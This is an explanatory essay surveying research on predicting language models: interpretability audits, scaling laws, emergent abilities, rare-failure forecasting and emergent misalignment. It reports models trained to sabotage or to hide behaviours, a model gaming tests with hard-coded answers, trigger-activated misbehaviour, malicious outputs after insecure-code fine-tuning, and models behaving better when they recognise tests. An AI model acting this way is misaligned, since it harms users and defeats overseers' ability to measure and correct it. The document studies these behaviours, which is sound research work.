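Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they sometimes helped a great deal. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with autoencoder features, but in 15 with varied opening text. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training to conceal it. On these models, no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

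The agent was responsible for some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same evidence. The researchers also planted these behaviours through narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces, so flaws that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

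In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit based on behaviour alone. Three of five models had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and a researcher had to identify them. He classified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 test conversations that an AI agent had produced for each model. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. None of the three had been trained to hide what it was doing, so the test was easier than one with a deceptive model would be.

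### Is the search for mechanisms misguided?

Hendrycks and Hiscott took DeepMind's results as further evidence that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain models through their neurons and circuits, was a poor investment. In May 2025, they called its returns "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work. They described several methods that had looked convincing at first. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In another case, the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT had an obvious theme, but the theme disappeared with a different collection of sentences.

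Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that the explanations researchers are looking for exist. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed, and an AI's decisions may be similar. They prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activation across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change behaviour, for example to make a model more honest. They point out that models often behave much as before after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

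Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of past methods is strong, but DeepMind's results support only part of their conclusion. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave a lower priority only to basic research on sparse autoencoders, although the newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay said they had done so for interpretability as a whole. The probe that beat the autoencoders also read the model's activations. Some of the best evidence for mechanisms came later, including the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues used to predict a model's mistake before they saw it. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not claim that models are unknowable. Representation engineering, the approach they favor, also studies the inside of a model by experiment, at a coarser scale.

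Marks agrees that interpretability should be shown to be useful in practice, and thinks that if detailed explanations will ever be useful, rough ones should be useful already. He expects explanations to help most where researchers can't collect examples that separate good behaviour from bad. For example, one model might give the answer it computes to be correct, while another gives the answer it predicts its human assessor will believe. If the assessor is right about every training example, both models behave identically on those examples, and a probe trained on them cannot learn the difference. Another commenter doubts that this problem would be common if researchers put enough effort into collecting better examples.

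Explanations of how a model works need their own tests, because being useful doesn't show that they are true. Usefulness is a sensible way to judge a tool, but a tool can work without explaining anything. A probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly without showing how the model processes them, much as doctors could use aspirin without knowing how it worked.

### Four checks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation of a network should be causal and falsifiable, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. The failures and successes above suggest four checks:

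- Apply the same method to a null model, such as a network with random parameters. If it produces equally good explanations there, their quality is no evidence that the trained model has learned anything.
- Use the explanation to predict what will happen with new inputs. The apparent theme of the BERT neuron failed this check.
- Intervene on the part in question, and see whether the output changes in the particular way the explanation predicts. Make a similar change elsewhere for comparison.
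- Compare the explanation with rivals, including other mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour. If the explanation is supposed to be useful for a task, compare it with simpler methods for that task too.

The third check works best when the prediction is specific. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

odds after the test = odds before × (probability of the result if the explanation is true ÷ probability if it is false)

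Suppose someone claims that a certain transistor in the 6502 microprocessor is essential to playing games, and finds that disabling it stops all three games tested. Even if the claim guarantees this result, the test multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 2.3, because disabling a random transistor stops all three games 44% of the time (1,560 ÷ 3,510). Now suppose an explanation of a language model predicts that swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model will change its answer from 8 legs to 6. If this happens 70% of the time when the explanation is true and only 1% of the time otherwise, one success multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 70.

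Even when a specific prediction succeeds, more than one explanation may still fit the results, as happened with the XOR network. Researchers can then look for an input or intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results. If no such test is possible even in principle, the explanations differ only in how they describe the network, and researchers can use whichever is more convenient.

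## How well can a model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

Interpretability requires a trained model, but developers also want to know how a model will turn out before they train it. A full-sized training run costs too much to repeat, and they have to choose the model's size and the amount of text in advance. They therefore train many small models and extrapolate from the results to a large one. This method has predicted the large model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, accurately enough to be the engineers' best evidence that language models follow laws. Predicting what a model will be able to do has been much harder.

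### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or its computing budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/*D*⁰·²⁸

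Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. No model's loss can fall below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many names could follow "My sister is called". The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text.

For 70 billion parameters, *N*⁰·³⁴ is about 4,870, so the second term is 0.083. For 1.4 trillion tokens, *D*⁰·²⁸ is about 2,520, so the third term is 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with that loss typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

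Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took roughly as much computing to train, but it had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, so Chinchilla should have been better, and it beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used.

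If nothing else changes, halving the formula's second term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes about 12 times as much text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered much of Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula did not fit it well. Its margins of error were also far too narrow, since justifying them would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula changes the loss calculated for Chinchilla only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but it raises the lowest possible loss from 1.69 to 1.82. This shrinks the estimated gap between the two from 0.25 to 0.16. Two formulas can therefore give similar losses for models like those already trained but different estimates of how much improvement remains possible.

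### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI made the most famous forecast of this kind for GPT-4. According to the model's technical report (2023), the company trained a series of small models by the same method and fitted the formula

*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *c* is the floor, and *b* is negative, so that more computing gives a lower loss. None of the small models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made the prediction soon after the main run began, without using any of its partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to it. The company measured the loss on its own program code, which was not in the training text.

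OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, this time from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. That forecast was good too, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes a task, called hindsight neglect, on which extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong forecast. The model has to say whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome. If someone risks $100 on a 5% chance of winning $10 and happens to win, the bet was still a bad one. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, but GPT-4 did very well.

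### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A low loss is useful only because of what it lets a model do, and some abilities seemed to appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. One example was arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and accuracy began to rise sharply only at 13 billion parameters.

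Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If the right sum is 4,731 and a model writes 4,732, the usual test gives it no more credit than a model that writes nonsense. A long answer is right only if every part of it is right, so steady improvement in the parts can look like a sudden improvement in the whole. If an answer takes ten steps and errors in them are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

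| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model must get ten steps right to answer a question, raising its accuracy per step from 50% to 70% would probably take its score on a 30-question test only from zero to about one right answer. A smaller improvement per step, from 90% to 99%, would raise its score from about 35% to 90%.

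Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer were wrong, and most of the jump disappeared. With a larger test set, they also found that the small models did better than guessing. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities reported as emergent appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. They also made small image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

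Their reply explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter. Someone who uses a model to add up an invoice needs every digit to be right, so for that person the change from 35% to 90% is real. To forecast the change, a developer must have thought of the task beforehand and know how accuracy per step will improve. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that loss on some of these tasks improved across the smaller models while accuracy stayed flat.

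Smoother scoring does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with a continuous score. The researchers could identify those values only after training models with losses above and below them.

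### From loss to test scores

Forecasting a test score usually takes two steps. Researchers first predict the model's loss on the right answers, then use the results of small models to convert that loss into an accuracy. The second step is hard because the loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. For example, a model that gives four options probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% gets the question right if the first option is correct. A larger model might give that option 40% but a wrong one 45%, and so get the question wrong despite having a lower loss.

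Such forecasts have had uneven results. When researchers used small models to predict how models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters would do on eight common tests, they came within 2 percentage points on four tests and were off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. Scores on those other four also varied considerably between neighbouring stages of the same training run, so part of the error was noise that no forecast could have removed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined published data on many tests and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

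Other forecasters leave loss out and extend the trend in the scores themselves, which works until developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Progress sped up on three of four measures at about that time, so extending the old trends would have underestimated it. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line still fitted best, so extending the old trend would have given the right forecast. Models taking that test have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training models for such conditions.

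Forecasts can also be too optimistic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at a given reliability, such as 80%, with length defined as the time a human expert needs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts that extend the trend in these lengths with data from November 2026 on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. The tasks that models could do there were much shorter than the forecasts implied, and between June and October their length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than predicted. But METR uses tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, and office work is messier. The data are therefore better evidence that test results are a poor guide to ordinary work than that the trend in test results has ended.

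### The loss figures of 2026

Leading developers used to keep their models' losses secret. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post gives them as "log-perplexity", which is the same as loss because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The loss, again measured on the company's own code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

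Those numbers are close together. They correspond to a typical probability for the right token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that produced new mathematics. The step from 40% to 47% gives no reason to expect new theorems. Pachocki, who has perhaps the best data in the world, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. He expects more important abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

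The rate of progress was also a surprise. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. For the nine months to November 2026, the old line would have predicted a fall of about 0.017, while the new one gives about 0.12.

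Some of the pattern could come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports a worry that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the losses on all the tokens in a passage add up to 225. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss is 0.90. If it splits the passage into 225 longer tokens, the average is 1.00, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Such a change could hide progress between those two models, but would not by itself explain a steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, because the test used little text.

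If the acceleration is real, it is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, training text and computing for one training method and don't include time. If the method stayed the same and computing grew by the same percentage every year, the loss would approach its floor more and more slowly. If the loss falls faster than before, then computing grew faster or the method improved. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI's own contribution to the work.

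Improvements in method can be large. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is a factor of 44, which a formula fitted in 2019 could not have predicted. The experiments used far less computing than commercial training runs, so the factors may differ for large models.

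### Same loss, different abilities

Loss also doesn't reflect much of what happens after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better.

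Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used. They compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o1 and o3 are reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning, and they score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both o1 and o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. The upper bound matters more for safety, because people want to know the most a model might be able to do.

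Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors with different ideas about how to slow AI development, so each has an interest in which measure the industry adopts. But they agree on the facts here. OpenAI's post lists the same weakness, noting that written reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

### Towards a theory

Scaling laws began as curves fitted to data, and researchers have since tried to explain why they hold. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed an explanation that would also explain how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. They suggest that a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with those it needs most often.

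Suppose that predicting a token takes exactly one skill, and that skill number *k* is needed for 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) of all tokens. The shares are ½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. A network that has the first *n* skills fails on the remaining 1/(*n* + 1) of the tokens, which is one in ten after 9 skills and one in a hundred after 99. Plotted over thousands of skills, the failures fall along a smooth curve of the kind in Hoffmann's formula, even though the network acquired each individual skill abruptly. For real text, the shares would have to shrink more slowly to match the smaller powers in that formula.

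Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task out of many small problems and found that networks behaved as the model predicts. Their evidence from language models is more tentative, but it fits with other work. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* found that the loss on individual examples can rise or fall suddenly while the average changes smoothly. The sudden rises need further explanation, since a network that only adds skills should not get worse at anything. Even if the model is right, nobody has the ordered list of skills that a forecaster would need to predict which ones appear at a loss of 0.69.

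Other theories start from networks that mathematicians can analyse exactly. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) that as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, its training follows a much simpler equation that they could solve. But each parameter in such a network barely moves from its random starting value, so, unlike real networks, it doesn't develop new features.

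Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues studied a different infinite limit, in which features do develop. Their *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses this limit to derive rules for adjusting the starting values and step sizes as a network gets wider, so that the settings that work best for a small network also work for a large one. They chose the settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter model by experimenting on one with 40 million parameters, and the large model did better than the published version of the same size. For this part of training, the theory reduces the trial and error that Stein and Raidl described, but it does not predict what the trained model will have learned.

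Astronomy had a similar gap between a law and its explanation. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the rule that the square of the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If time is measured in Earth years and distance in multiples of the Earth's average distance from the Sun, the square divided by the cube is 1 for every planet. Kepler could use the rule to predict an orbit but had no correct account of why it held. Jupiter's moons follow the same rule with a different constant, about 1,047, which someone who knew only Kepler's law would have to find by measuring a moon's orbit. Newton's theory of gravity explains this constant as the Sun's mass divided by Jupiter's.

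People who know a scaling law understand language models roughly as Kepler understood planets. They can predict one quantity very well under conditions they have already measured, and that is real knowledge of a lawful system. But when a company changes its training text or method, nobody can calculate the new constants from theory, so the company has to train and measure another set of small models.

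## How well can a finished model's behaviour be predicted by testing it?

Once a model is finished, developers can test it directly instead of extrapolating from smaller models. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, then change one word and ask again, much as psychologists study people and biologists study animals. Such tests predict a model's common behaviour well, but they are far less informative about rare behaviour and situations nobody thought to test.

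### Studying models from outside

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) describes a thought experiment in which a laboratory releases a model with an entirely new design. The model beats every existing one and is too expensive for anyone to train another. Tools for examining attention would be useless, because it has no attention, but researchers could still test whether it repeats phrases too often or copies unfamiliar names from the prompt, as older models do. Something similar has already happened. The field moved from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, before anyone could explain how the older kind worked.

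Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that takes an input and predicts some aspect of the output, such as its language. They judge a rule by how much uncertainty it removes and by how short it is. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions in French and half in English. Someone who knows only this has one bit of uncertainty about the language of the next answer. The rule "it answers in the language of the question" removes the whole bit if it always holds, and about 0.53 bits if it holds nine times in ten.

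Interpretability researchers can try to explain rules of this kind. For example, researchers first noticed that transformers could reuse new names introduced in a prompt, and others later found the attention components that copy them.

To find a rule, experimenters vary one factor and keep the rest fixed. If they want to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who spell badly, they can take several hundred questions, add spelling mistakes to a copy of each, and collect many answers to each version, because the output is partly random. They should then predict the results for questions they didn't use to form the hypothesis. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this approach when they altered mathematics problems by changing only the names or only the numbers.

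Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, considers several objections to this research. One is that companies replace models so quickly that findings may be out of date within a year. Another is that models are tools, and nobody runs experiments on toaster ovens. Trott replies that people designed toaster ovens with a mechanism in mind. If someone had accidentally made toast by joining some wires, people would have rushed to find out why. Trott is more critical of how people do the research. A screenshot of one conversation can be interesting, but it is almost never enough to establish whether a model has a general ability, and people who post screenshots seldom specify what result would have proved them wrong.

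### No failures in ten thousand tests

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and developers test it on *n* inputs drawn at random from the ones it will meet in use. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually estimate the highest plausible failure rate, *p*, by setting the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests to 5% and solving for *p*. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The test results are thus consistent with anything from zero to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

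If a model passes every test, doubling the number of tests only halves the upper bound on its failure rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that models with nearly perfect scores on ordinary tests can still differ greatly in reliability. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time, yet both would probably get full marks on a test of 100 questions. Showing that a model is right 99.999% of the time takes about 300,000 tests if it fails none, and more if it fails any.

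These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. If users start asking for something the test set lacks, the bound does not apply to those requests.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply once in 5,000 attempts, and its developers can estimate that probability even if they never see the harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment would be to produce a harmful answer.

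They found that the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern. Let *p* be the probability of a harmful answer that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.8, and the developers have measured only the first two rows:

| Prompts (*n*) | −ln *p* | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
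| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.034% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.12 | 0.60% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote the prompts, and in most of the tests the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were.

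They also estimated the combined risk from many prompts, which can be high even when the risk from each one is low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 86%.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real users' prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Such forecasts can fail badly when the deployment contains a rare type of prompt that the test set lacks. If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, fitting the line differently will not help.

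Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to be more predictable, using the forecast's error as the loss. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they allowed only small changes to the model, the typical improvement was a factor of about 3.

Aranguri and Pernice, whose work Goodfire published in May 2026, estimated rare failures with the help of a less safe version of the same model. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a copy that someone had altered so that it rarely refuses anything. Before choosing each token, they mixed the scores that the two versions gave to every possible next token. With *α* as the share of the original model,

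mixed score = *α* × original score + (1 − *α*) × altered score

As *α* rose towards 1, the mixture complied with harmful requests less often. Once the rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell in roughly a straight line. If a mixture complied 10% of the time at *α* = 0.5 and 1% at *α* = 0.6, extending the line would give a rate of one in a million for the original model, where *α* = 1. The researchers then took requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify those it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method identified them as well as plain repetition did, and needed up to 30 times fewer attempts.

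The straight line has been observed, but no theory explains it. The two versions may also fail in different ways. A reader of the work gave the example of testing how often a model insults its users. If the altered version's most common insult is "numbskull" and the original's is "buffoon", mixing in more of the altered version gives little information about how often the original says "buffoon", and the estimate comes out too low.

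*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also uses unsafe versions of the model, but corrects for how much more likely those versions are to give each harmful answer. It reports estimating probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures.

### A surprise from insecure code

All these methods require someone to decide first which failure to test for. In February 2025, researchers described one that almost nobody had been looking for. The later journal version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model further training on a small set of examples. Each answer was code with a security flaw, such as a command that lets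 anyone overwrite a file, and nothing in the answer mentioned the flaw.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But its answers also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband hire a killer. The researchers asked eight open questions many times each, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

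The eight questions were a selection, and the choice of questions affects the measured rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on a wider set of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues then changed one part of the experiment at a time:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect.
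- Nor did models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class about security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough either.
- Models trained to accept harmful requests did accept them, but did not turn malicious in other conversations. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.

These comparisons led the researchers to suspect that the misalignment depended on the intent the answers implied. Code with a hidden flaw suggests an author who wants to harm the user, while the same code in a security lesson does not. Base models, which have not been trained to behave as assistants, also became misaligned, so assistant training could not be the sole cause.

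The form of the question had a large effect. Misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, like the training examples, and even models that had seemed unaffected then gave some. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

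### Characters inside the model

Four months after the first report, OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

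The most powerful of the ten features that stood out, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features were active in sarcastic text, including satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character is an efficient way for training to make insecure code more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to express that character's views on other subjects, such as humanity and marriage.

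The toxic persona feature turned out to be a useful warning sign. The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found misaligned answers only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. But the feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the score on the behavioural test was still zero. They also reversed the effect by fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code, which brought the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%.

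That cure may be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models given further training on harmless data no longer showed the misalignment on general tests, but still showed it on prompts that resembled the original training examples.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tested the persona explanation in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, and found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one of these features made a model misaligned in 62% of its answers, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning had, while strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but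 training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from the same material did. This suggests that the persona explanation is incomplete, and that something about the form or phrasing of the examples matters as well as their subject.

Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. From the difference in the model's activations, Nadaf derived a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

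These are strong results for a single model, but the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the block may have prevented more than the change of character. Nadaf's model also did not reproduce one of the original comparisons, because the versions trained on insecure code meant for teaching gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on code with hidden flaws. A rival theory is that harmful training breaks down the distinctions between a model's characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to find out whether this happens or whether a model can shift towards a harmful character while keeping its characters distinct.

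### For unknowability or against it?

Betley and colleagues acknowledge that emergent misalignment surprised even specialists. Anyone who had tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have missed it. People who think language models are unpredictable can fairly cite this result, because the developers knew the architecture, the loss and all 6,000 training examples, and still did not foresee it.

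It is poor evidence that models are unknowable, though. Within months, researchers had identified conditions that produce the effect, features that control it, and a signal that appears before the bad behaviour does. Other groups reproduced much of this in different models. Further experiments can address the remaining disagreements, such as why villain stories don't have the same effect as question-and-answer pairs.

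The episode does show that a list of known problems gives little protection against new ones. Wang and colleagues say their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could produce it at will. Even someone who reads the training data may not see a problem coming. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although a person reading the lists would have seen only numbers.

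### Why models are awkward subjects

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model exactly, but small changes in a test can change the result. Anthropic wrote in late 2026 that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Tests that ask only one question can also miss a model that responds well to the first message in a conversation but badly to the fifth.

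A score may also measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals, but would fail a user who needed help.

Companies change models behind the same product name, so outside researchers, who often have no copy of the earlier model, can't always repeat their own experiments.

Models sometimes recognise tests, which is a more troubling problem. A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial, and then behave better than it would in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises all of them, the developers will measure zero however many tests they run. The earlier formula for the upper bound fails here because the tests are no longer a fair sample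 of real use.

Models can sometimes recognise tests, which casts doubt on the 2023 view of Holtzman and colleagues that researchers could observe a model without disturbing it. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, which Goodfire published in May 2026, found that tests overstate a model's safety when its output shows that it has recognised the test. Researchers can respond by building tests from real conversations or looking for signs of recognition inside the model. In June, Goodfire published a method that monitors recognition through the scores a model gives to possible next tokens.

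### What companies could not rule out

Developers have begun to publish formal arguments that their models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, but listed several ways it might be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, and some misalignment might appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

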